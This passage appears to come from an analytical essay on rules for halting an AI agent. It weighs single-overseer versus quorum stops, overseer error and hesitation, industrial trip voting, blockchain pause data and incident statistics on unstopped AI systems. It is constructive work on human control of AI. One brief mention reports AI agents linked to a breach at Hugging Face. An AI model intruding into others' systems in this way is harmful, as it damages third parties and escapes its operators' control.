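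Another of their results is that the best quorum grows as a committee gains members, though by less than the number added. This counts against the single-overseer rule in large organizations, because adding overseers while keeping k at 1 makes false halts steadily more likely. The last column below gives the ratio L/C at which letting any one overseer halt the agent becomes better than requiring two, assuming one day in a hundred is dangerous.

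| Overseers | Dangers missed | Safe days halted | L/C needed to beat a two-order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 4.0% | 8 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 5.9% | 20 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 119 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 18.3% | about 10,500 |

When one of ten overseers raises an alarm, it has to be weighed against the nine who checked and saw nothing. A hospital that keeps adding people who can halt the system will soon get more false halts with very little extra protection.

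Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule in a more general framework. When overseers differ in skill, the best rule gives their orders different weights. Suppose the pharmacist notices 90% of dangers and raises false alarms on only 1% of safe days, while her four colleagues are as before. If she alone orders a halt, the odds of danger rise to about 2.5 times their initial level, even if all four colleagues have checked and disagree. If the finance officer alone orders one, the odds fall to about a fifth of their initial level, because the pharmacist would probably have noticed a real danger. With one dangerous day in a hundred, her order justifies a halt when L/C exceeds about 40, and his when it exceeds about 480. For ratios in between, the hospital could let the pharmacist halt the agent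 alone and require a second order from anyone else.

*Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and The Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Koh, 2003) found that the two extreme rules, letting one member decide and requiring unanimity, are optimal only in limited circumstances when members evaluate a project one after another and each evaluation has a cost. These rules do better when an organization can also choose how many people evaluate each project. A hospital may not have that choice, because the law or a contract may put the regulator's inspector and the vendor's engineer on its list of overseers.

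### When overseers make the same mistakes

All these figures assume independence, which fails if the five overseers all rely on the vendor's log. Suppose that 10% of dangers never appear in it and that each overseer notices 60% of the rest. The single-overseer rule then misses

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4⁵ = 10.9%

of dangers, about eleven times as many as before. Adding overseers hardly helps. Ten of them would still miss 10.01%, and no number could bring the figure below 10%, but going from five to ten would nearly double the rate of false halts. One overseer who also sees the suppliers' invoices would be worth more than five others reading the log.

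Shared mistakes also weaken the case for majority rule. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a cause that affects every overseer, such as a corrupted log entry that makes a routine order look enormous. Majority rule then halts the agent on 0.21% of safe days, roughly 26 times as often as it would if the overseers' mistakes were independent. If any one overseer can halt the agent, the rate falls slightly, from 9.6% to 8.9%, because some of the false alarms now coincide. If all five overseers always judged alike, every k-of-n rule would give the same result as one overseer.

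Safety engineers often assume that a fixed fraction of component failures share a cause. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, which draws on failure reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, few people outside the nuclear industry had systematically checked that assumption against experience. A hospital could estimate the fraction for its own overseers by staging harmless test incidents and recording who notices each one.

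Counting votes can fail more seriously when someone may have influenced the voters. *When Consensus Acquits* notes that the standard analysis of collective verdicts assumes judges receive independent evidence. If an outsider may have captured the court, a conviction with a dissenting vote can deserve more trust than a unanimous one. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as having such a rule. In the hospital, silence from all five overseers is therefore poor evidence of safety when the vendor controls what they see. An objection from the one overseer who has other information deserves more weight than it has in the independent model.

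### The unilateralist's curse

The cases so far assume that each overseer either has or hasn't noticed a danger, but overseers often disagree about the less definite question of whether the benefits of letting a system continue outweigh the risks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes this kind of disagreement among people who all want what is best for everyone. In one example, each of twenty nations can cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen judge it a bad idea, but the earth is cooled anyway because the twentieth judges it a good one and releases them.

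In their model, an initiative has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. One agent is enough to carry out the initiative, so the highest estimate decides. If V* is negative, the probability that somebody wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. This probability rises toward 1 as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse. Nobody has to be selfish, and the individual estimates do not have to be biased. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where, as Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, explains, the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

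The same thing happens in reverse when any member of a group can block an initiative. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he stayed in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest differences of judgment. In these cases the lowest estimate decides, and the mathematics is the same except for the sign. The single-overseer rule gives each overseer such a veto.

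Suppose that letting the hospital's agent continue is worth +1, in whatever units the hospital uses, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 1. An overseer wrongly orders a halt if her estimate falls below zero, which requires an error below −1. The probability is 16%. The probability that at least one of five overseers does so is

1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%

The lowest of the five estimates averages about −0.16, although the true value is +1 and no overseer is biased. Under majority rule, the agent would wrongly stop only 3% of the time.

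The chance of a false halt is 58% here, compared with 9.6% earlier, because the value of letting the system continue is closer to zero. The earlier figure assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% per overseer, which corresponds to a value of about two standard errors, large enough to be fairly clear to everyone. The curse is worst when the true value is close to zero, which is also when a false halt sacrifices the least.

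The model is less informative about disasters because it assumes that estimates are equally accurate whatever the stakes, which makes a very harmful system easy to recognize. If continuing were worth −3, a single overseer would let the system go on only about once in 740 cases, and a majority would almost never do so. Letting any one overseer halt the system would then add almost nothing. The rule's value depends on dangers that are both grave and hard to see, such as a lethal purchase that looks like sensible preparation for a shortage. The curse is therefore a stronger objection to the rule when the system's worst failures would be obvious to most of its overseers.

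### Which remedies work in an emergency

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts. The pharmacist could learn about the coming shortage, or her colleagues could learn that the dose makes no clinical sense. Bostrom and colleagues concede that communication takes time, that the parties may not be able to identify one another, and that disagreement can survive full discussion. The hospital's overseers at least know who is on the list. But the agent keeps buying while they talk, so in an emergency this remedy works better after a pause than before one.

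Another remedy requires no communication. Bidders who understand the winner's curse bid less than their own estimate, because they ask what the item is probably worth if their bid is the highest. An overseer could likewise ask what continuing is worth if her estimate is the lowest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far people should adjust when the true value follows a normal distribution centered on zero, with the same spread as the errors in their estimates. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1.

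For four overseers with a veto, the equivalent is for each to order a halt only if their own estimate is below −1. If continuing is really worth +1, this reduces the chance of a false halt from 50% to 9%. If continuing is really worth −1, it raises the chance of a missed halt from 0.06% to 6%. The threshold makes sense when missed halts and false halts are about equally harmful, but not when a missed halt could be catastrophic. It also depends on the overseers knowing how many of them are watching and all using the same threshold. Nobody can work out the threshold in the middle of an incident, but a hospital could do so beforehand and give its overseers a simple written trigger, such as an order above a certain quantity.

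The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people are often wrong to treat the curse as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone, because agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. That is a fair correction to the 58% figure, which assumes that each overseer ignores the others. The argument is less reassuring about missed halts, because overseers who are cautious about using a veto let the system run.

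People can also keep their own beliefs and defer to the group only in how they act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule under which the tallest person decides. The rule removes the bias toward acting and performs well in their simulation, but the decision then depends on one person, as it does when only one person has the authority to halt.

Bostrom and colleagues consider a majority vote more promising, since it uses the median estimate and so ignores outliers. In their simulation, it performs close to the best possible. But voting takes time, and if the hospital's overseers must abide by the vote, the hospital has in effect adopted the three-of-five rule. When a vote is impractical, they suggest imagining its result. The pharmacist could do this in seconds, but if she predicts the vote correctly and follows the result, she will never halt the agent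 against her colleagues' wishes, which is the one thing the single-overseer rule allows her to do.

Whistleblowers raise a similar difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote might include the wider public, and that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than unsuccessful ones. They admit that the historical record does not clearly favor conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against their principle. Most of the historical cases involve publishing or inventing something that others wanted to suppress, so they are weak evidence about vetoes. A lone halt is closer to suppression, although its purpose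 may be the same as Ellsberg's.

### Overseers who anticipate one another

Research on juries suggests that overseers might hold back from halting a system without anyone advising them to. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring unanimity to convict, which many people assume protects the innocent, can make a jury more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty when jurors think strategically. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. If they have, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts may reason that she should vote to convict as well.

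Under the single-overseer rule, the system continues only if every overseer allows it. An overseer's order to halt makes a difference only if none of the others has given one. If she assumes they are competent and paying attention, their silence is a reason to doubt her own alarm.

Suppose one day in a hundred is dangerous and a missed halt is 50 times as bad as a false one. If all five overseers acted on every alarm, a lone alarm would not justify a halt, so each overseer would have a reason to ignore some of hers. But if they ignored most alarms, the others' silence would be weak evidence of safety, and each would have a reason to act on her own alarm. In equilibrium, each acts on about 84% of her alarms. The single-overseer rule then misses 3.1% of dangers, three times the simple model's figure, and still halts the agent on 8.1% of safe days. Ignoring some alarms lowers the expected loss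 slightly, but a two-of-five rule whose overseers act on every alarm would halve it. This differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which people hold back because they hope someone else will take on the burden of acting.

The evidence that people reason like this is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six that decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but the groups' decisions matched the theory less well.

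*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity by accounting for mistrials and communication between jurors. Both matter for overseers. If they can talk, the pharmacist does not have to guess what her colleagues' silence means. And a pause resembles a mistrial more than an acquittal, because the group can consider the question again. An overseer who knows that her order will lead to a review has less reason to suppress a doubt than one who thinks it will settle the matter.

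### What industrial safety systems do

Chemical plants and oil platforms have long used voting to decide when to shut down. Sensors monitor for a dangerous condition such as high pressure, and a controller closes valves if enough of them detect it. Engineers name the voting rule by the number of signals required, such as one-out-of-two or two-out-of-three, and call a false halt a spurious trip.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in a set of engineering lecture slides titled *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, show that a k-out-of-n group of sensors still works if n − k sensors fail to respond, and avoids a false trip if no more than k − 1 give a false signal. A one-out-of-three group still works if two sensors fail to respond, but one false signal trips it. A two-out-of-three group tolerates one fault of each kind. By the same formula, if any one of five overseers can halt an AI system, four can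 miss a danger and the system will still be halted, but one false alarm is enough to cause a false halt.

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives formulas for how often false trips occur. Let λ be the rate at which one sensor gives false signals, β the fraction of those signals that share a cause, and MDT the average time it takes to restore a faulty sensor. Then

one-out-of-two: 2λ

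two-out-of-three: 6(1 − β)²λ² × MDT + βλ

In the one-out-of-two arrangement, a false signal from either sensor stops the plant. With two-out-of-three, a false trip requires false signals from two sensors, either from a shared cause or because the second fails before someone repairs the first. Suppose each sensor gives ten false signals per million hours, repairs take 24 hours and 5% of false signals share a cause. One-out-of-two then produces a false trip about every six years, and two-out-of-three about every 220 years. Shared causes account for nearly all of the false trips under two-out-of-three.

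Adding a third sensor and requiring two of the three to agree reduces safety very little. If each sensor fails undetected once per million hours, engineers test it once a year, and 5% of failures share a cause as before, Ye's formulas imply that one-out-of-two would miss about 0.024% of real emergencies and two-out-of-three about 0.029%.

The two-out-of-three vote used in industry isn't necessarily right for AI systems. It works in industry because each sensor is very reliable, so two of the three will almost always detect a real emergency. If overseers each notice only 60% of dangers, requiring two orders out of three would miss 35% of dangers, while letting either of two overseers order a halt would miss 16%. The single-overseer rule is most useful when overseers are poor at spotting dangers but seldom raise false alarms. If they become good at spotting dangers and still seldom raise false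 alarms, requiring a second order does less harm.

Ye's pipeline example also shows that deciding to halt and carrying out the halt can follow different rules. At least two of three pressure sensors must report a problem, but closing either of two valves then stops the flow. A hospital could likewise require two orders before halting its agent, then send the halt order to both the server running the agent and the system that gives the agent access to suppliers, so that the halt still works if one fails to respond.

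False trips can also lead to missed ones. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a safety system that trips too often and may bypass it, temporarily or for good. A hospital whose agent stops every ten days might remove overseers from the list or route urgent orders around the agent's controls. The 1.0% miss rate would then no longer apply, because it holds only if every halt order takes effect.

The process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, requires designers to state the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function. Ye says engineers often neglect this because they are preoccupied with failures to trip. A hospital adopting the single-overseer rule could set a similar limit on false halts. To keep them to 1% of safe days with five independent overseers, each overseer could raise a false alarm on no more than about 0.2% of safe days, a tenth of the rate in the example.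 If training and better information could not achieve that, the hospital would have to have fewer overseers, require a second order or accept more false halts.

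## Whether people use the power to stop, and how fast

The case for the single-overseer rule depends on an overseer halting the system when she sees a danger, and doing so sooner than a committee could. The strategic overseers described above sometimes held back because they doubted their own alarms. An overseer who is certain of the danger may also hold back if she expects a colleague to act and doesn't want to be the one explaining the late deliveries.

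### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this problem as a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit a whole group. Suppose each of n overseers knows that the hospital's agent is doing something dangerous. If at least one orders a halt, everyone gains b, but each overseer who orders it loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody orders a halt, everyone gets zero.

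Let q be the probability that any one overseer holds back. An overseer who acts gets b − c for certain. One who holds back gets b unless the other n − 1 all hold back too, so on average she gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If everyone sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't, these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise each overseer would always choose the better one. That gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the probability that all n hold back is

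P(nobody acts) = qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Overseers | Each one acts (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

A lone overseer always acts, since b is larger than c. Each additional overseer makes the others so much less likely to act that the chance of nobody acting rises, approaching c/b in a very large group.

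In the independent model of the previous section, adding overseers always reduced missed halts. We can combine the two models by supposing that each overseer notices 60% of dangers, as before, and that c/b is 0.1. With three overseers, anyone who notices a danger should act, because there is a 16% chance that both of the others missed it. The group then misses 6.4% of dangers. With four, an overseer who notices a danger has some reason to leave it to the others, but the group misses only 4.6%, the lowest rate for any number of overseers in this example. With five it misses 5.6%, compared with 1.0% if they all acted on what they noticed, and with ten it misses 7.7%.

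These results depend on the strong assumptions that the overseers are identical, decide at the same moment, cannot talk to one another and all follow the same strategy. The game has n other equilibria, one for each overseer, in which that overseer always acts and the rest never do. Those equilibria never produce a missed halt, but the group needs a way to settle who acts. Diekmann concluded that only the version with free communication has a definitive answer to what a rational player should do.

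A duty roster can settle in advance who should order a halt. If the pharmacist is on duty tonight and faces a penalty larger than c for ignoring a danger, she does best to order the halt whatever she expects her colleagues to do. The other four can still halt the agent in case she is asleep, but knowing that she is on duty gives them more reason to leave it to her. A hospital that relies on a roster should therefore check that the person on duty is watching.

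Penalizing every overseer when nobody acts helps less. A penalty of s for each changes the ratio c/b in the formula to c/(b + s). With five overseers and a penalty as large as b, the chance that nobody acts falls from 5.6% to 2.4%. Protecting overseers from blame for a reasonable halt reduces c directly. Cutting c to a tenth, without the penalty, lowers the chance from 5.6% to 0.3%. But an overseer who loses nothing by ordering a halt has less reason to check first.

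Requiring more overseers to order a halt changes the temptation to wait. If all of them must order it, the pharmacist can't leave the halt to someone else, so she will act if she expects the others to join her. But if she expects even one of them to refuse, she has no reason to take on the burden of ordering a halt that won't take effect.

### What people do in experiments

People volunteer more than the theory predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Players knew their group's size and decided without seeing what the others did.

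| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Groups with at least one volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% at €5, 41% at €8 |
| 15 | 20% | 11% | All 12 groups |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | Both groups |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | Both groups |

The formula predicted that fewer than 1% of people in the group of about 100 would volunteer at €5, with an even chance that nobody would. About a fifth of them did. The groups that failed were small. Kopányi-Peuker tested only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the results for large groups are better evidence about how individuals behave than about how often such groups fail. The costs were also high, at half or more of the benefit. An overseer who might prevent a death by having an awkward conversation gives up much less relative to the benefit.

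Other experiments have had mostly similar results. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), they support the prediction that each person contributes less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that the group fails more often. Kopányi-Peuker reviews a study by Goeree and colleagues in which groups of two to twelve played 20 rounds, and larger groups were more likely to produce a volunteer. In a study by Murnighan and colleagues, people became more willing to contribute as the number of volunteers needed rose, which would make sense if they were reluctant to rely on others once their own contribution mattered more. But the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody was paid.

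The results on speed are less encouraging. Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that benefited all three. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, they did so only in the last moments. These players lost nothing by waiting, whereas the hospital's agent would keep buying sedatives in the meantime. A real emergency also has no visible countdown, so people can't see when they have to stop waiting. However, Otsubo and Rapoport found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicted.

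The popular belief that groups fail to act comes largely from the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which nearly 40 neighbors supposedly watched without calling for help. Later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. Prompted by such cases, the psychologists Darley and Latané staged a seizure and measured whether a subject reported it. Subjects were less likely to report it when they believed more people were present. But each group contained only one real subject among assistants, so the experiment didn't measure how often a whole group fails to act.

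### The escalator at Davis station

People can fail to press even the escalator button described earlier, which seems to avoid most of these difficulties because pressing it takes only a second. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past him before one called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez puts the call at about 20 minutes. Two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

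The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain this case well. A dozen people passed over 18 minutes, so they may often have been alone with him, with nobody to leave the job to. The riders who pulled at him were willing to make some effort, but they may not have thought of the button, or may not have understood how much danger he was in. The case is also unusual. Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who studied security footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten.

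After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of the rider pressed the button and that the rider hurt a hand. The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the death or having somebody close by, and two incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

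Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. An operator that makes a stop control harder to find to prevent false halts also accepts that people will more often fail to stop the machine when they should, even though everyone's formal authority to stop it is unchanged.

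### Workers and pilots who can stop the job

Unlike riders, who just happen to be present, workers have training and a role. Many employers give every worker "stop-work authority", permission to halt a job that looks unsafe. The legal right behind it in the United States is narrower. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, as Perez describes it, an employee may refuse work that he reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. That right does not let him shut down the plant for everyone else.

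Toyota's andon cord is the most famous example of giving workers such a power. An assembly-line worker who spots a defect pulls the cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem together before the car reaches the end of the work area. Some hospitals have copied the idea and let any member of staff "stop the line" when a patient may be at risk. We can learn little about missed halts from how often workers pull a cord unless someone also counts the defects they noticed and let pass. Even so, managers often tell the story as proof that people will use a stop if the company's culture supports them. The cord's design is more useful as an example, because workers have little to lose by pulling a cord that brings help before it stops the line.

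Aviation has data on how often people stop when they should. An approach is "unstable" when the aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits. The pilots are then supposed to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Perez, citing a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, reports that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Diffusion of responsibility can hardly explain this, since there are usually only two pilots and both have a clear duty to act.

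The other 97% are not all missed halts in the sense used here, because the limits are deliberately cautious and most of those aircraft presumably land safely. Those safe landings may partly explain why pilots continue. A pilot who has continued several unstable approaches without trouble has learned that the rule can be broken, while a go-around uses time and fuel and has to be explained. The hospital's overseers would learn the same lesson if they ignored several alarms and nothing went wrong. A written trigger like the one suggested earlier would then not be enough by itself. Airlines have turned to automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A hospital could go further and have the controller automatically pause any unusually large sedative order, so that no overseer has to choose to step in.

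### How long emergency stops take

Blockchain finance has unusually good records of how long emergency stops take. Its programs, called protocols, hold customers' money and run automatically, and many include a way to pause the program or freeze an account when a thief exploits a flaw. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency mechanism could have applied in 601 of them, and somebody used one in 130 of those, or 22%. Many of the protocols in the remaining incidents may have had no such mechanism, so people did not necessarily hesitate to use one.

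For 52 cases, Elem and Talmon verified the timing, the outcome and who held the authority to act.

| Who could order the stop | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| A delegated committee | 9 | About 60–90 minutes (median) | 54.4% |
| A vote or similar community process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

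The times are in the expected order, but the first row does not isolate the single-overseer rule. Elem and Talmon count any fixed group of key-holders as a "signer set", whether one signature is enough or several people must sign. Their examples include the October 2022 halt of BNB Chain, when validators, who process the network's transactions, coordinated to stop it. A design that needs only one signature might be faster than 30 minutes, but these data do not show by how much.

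The success rates misleadingly seem to favor the slowest method. Each rate is an average of the percentages given to individual cases, which are apparently close to the share of the money saved. In the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui network, validators froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen, and the case scores 73%. They blocked the thief's accounts before anyone voted, and the vote then authorized returning the money. A freeze also came first in the Gnosis case, where the recovery approved by vote took about 30 days. Most of the five votes are therefore better evidence about recovering money than about stopping a theft in progress. The gap between committees and key-holders is harder to dismiss, but it is based on nine committee cases, and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

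Elem and Talmon weigh speed against its costs with a simple model. If an incident has probability p and causes damage D per minute until someone contains it after T minutes, then

expected cost = K + p × (T × D + B)

B is the disruption the stop causes, and K is the standing cost of giving someone the power to stop. A protocol incurs K even if nobody ever uses that power, because customers may trust the protocol less. Replacing a committee that takes 75 minutes with a key-holder who takes 30 saves 45 × p × D, and is worthwhile if K rises by less than that. The full model sums this calculation over several types of incident. It has no separate term for false halts, so a hospital would have to add the losses calculated in the previous section.

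The 45 minutes matter only for harms that take about that long to unfold. Some blockchain thefts finish within a single block of transactions, too fast for any person to stop. When a thief attacked Cork Protocol in May 2025, the team paused its remaining markets within about an hour, but the thief had already emptied the market he targeted. Sonic Labs froze suspected accounts within two hours of another attack and still lost 78.5% of the funds there, because the attacker had found a way to move money out of a frozen account through an unfrozen one.

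These figures also measure time from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time before anyone notices. The 2022 theft of about $625 million from the Ronin Bridge went undetected for six days. In the Hugging Face breach, the company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. Shortening the decision from 90 minutes to 30 would have made little difference in either case. Someone who could have recognized the activity earlier would have helped far more, even if that person needed a colleague's agreement to stop it.

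### One signature beside several

A protocol can have both a stop that needs one signature and a stop that needs several. In March 2024, a proposal at the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs only one signature. It stops the processing of transactions in Liqwid's markets and is meant for failures of the price feeds that determine how much customers can borrow. Liqwid also has a Pause Guardian, which needs four signatures. Elem and Talmon describe the pair as a layered defense, in which the switch is fast and the guardian adds oversight but takes longer to coordinate.

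The proposal sets a design target of 5 to 15 minutes for the switch to work, but this is not a measured result. Elem and Talmon classified Liqwid's pause of a market during a crash in October 2025 as the act of a delegated body, so it is not evidence about the single-signature switch either. The arrangement also differs from a pure single-overseer rule because one named team can act alone, while members of the guardian need one another's agreement.

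The closest equivalent for the hospital would be to let the pharmacist stop new orders of controlled drugs on her own, but require two overseers to stop the whole agent. A narrow halt disrupts her colleagues' work less, so she has less reason to hesitate. Among the verified blockchain cases, stops of one account or feature took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for stops of a whole protocol or network, and their average success was slightly higher, at 43.5% against 40.4%. These differences are too small to show that narrow stops are better, but there is no sign that they are slower or less effective.

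How people react to a halt may also affect whether the next overseer orders one. Elem and Talmon used software to score the sentiment of 20 posts about Liqwid's October pause, which averaged a mildly favorable +0.20 on a scale from −1 to +1. Fifty Twitter posts about emergency pauses in general averaged −0.13. The samples are small, and software that scores words can misread sarcasm or technical language. Still, users seem to have viewed this pause more favorably than emergency pauses in general, which is some reassurance to an overseer who fears blame.

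### AI systems that nobody stopped

Perez examined how often anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He then excluded incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%.

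Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, administrative orders for 58, courts for 41 and cloud or platform providers for 34. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for the other 32. In one company decision, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages.

In 340 of the 972 retained incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. These incidents bear most directly on the single-overseer rule. Across all the retained incidents, someone used a stop in about 41% of the cases where one was available. This figure may understate how often people stop systems, because the database mostly collects things that went wrong, and an overseer who pauses a system before it does any harm is unlikely to appear in it. The analysis also doesn't record how many people could have stopped each system or whether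 they had noticed the danger, so it cannot show whether they were waiting for one another.

In the other 632 cases, a stop was possible, but Perez found that either the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology was missing. The share of each depends heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
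|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Naming more people who may order a halt could help directly in cases where people lacked the authority to stop the system, but not where the technology to carry out a halt was missing, because their orders would have no effect.

These classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was or could have been available in only about 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on availability was a weak 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even when the models agree, both can be wrong. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification of five, though he had picked hard or high-stakes cases. He has no agreement figure for the division between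 missing authority and missing technology. That division also depends on a convention that counts harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as gaps in authority, even though no technology can reliably screen such content in advance.

Stopping a system is also hard to distinguish from withdrawing it afterward. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counted as a stop. A shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one colliding with a child did not, because the harm was already done.

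For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, as the hospital's agent does, technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent. People stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for tools that do not act on their own. But the models were least reliable at classifying how autonomous a system was, and most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, too few to estimate how often the operators of a purchasing agent would lack a working stop.

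## Whether stopping is the safe default

Suppose the hospitals' stop works and the overseers are willing to use it. The single-overseer rule still needs a reason to side with the one overseer who wants to stop the agent against the four who want it to continue. The obvious reason is that stopping is the safe choice when people disagree. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A halted system is in a safe state, meaning that neither the system nor anything that depends on it goes on to cause serious harm.
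2. A delay costs less than the harm that continuing might cause.
3. People can undo a halt, but they cannot undo some harms.
4. The overseer who dissents may know something that the others do not.

If all four premises hold, the hospitals lose a little time when the dissenter is wrong and may avoid a disaster when she is right. The first premise matters most, because the other three matter little if the halt itself does serious harm.

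### Machines that are dangerous to stop

There is good reason to expect a stopped machine to be safe, since it takes no new actions. Engineers often design equipment to stop when something fails, and in many chemical plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process toward a safe state. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers were designed to shut the plant down if they failed, and according to Perez, investigators discovered the malware only because it had accidentally caused such a shutdown.

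That stop depended on careful preparation, and other systems need different kinds. Perez sorts interruptions into four types.

| Type | Typical case | What an abrupt stop can do | What a safe stop needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Make riders fall | A button within reach |
| Sequenced | Chemical plant | Release heat, pressure or toxic gas | Steps in a fixed order |
| Networked | Railway | Endanger following trains and trap passengers | Coordination along the line |
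| Distributed | AI agent | Leave work half done or still running elsewhere | Action at several sites, often by several companies |

The first premise is most nearly true of the escalator. Even there, operators make routine halts with a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually, while the emergency button stops them at once and can throw riders off balance. Freeing a trapped rider is clearly worth that risk.

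Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the accident that the stop was meant to prevent. A reactor may hold hot, pressurized material in the middle of a reaction. If a power cut stops the cooling pumps, the reaction keeps producing heat, which speeds it up, and the pressure can rise until the vessel releases toxic or flammable gas. Operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order. Under US workplace safety law, even a court that halts a dangerous operation must let the workers who can stop it "in a safe and orderly manner" stay to do so.

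The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. For an AI agent, cutting power to its server would resemble category 0. Letting it finish its current step, save its work and exit before the server shuts down would resemble category 1, and pausing it on a running server would resemble category 2. The order "halt" alone doesn't specify which kind of stop the overseer wants.

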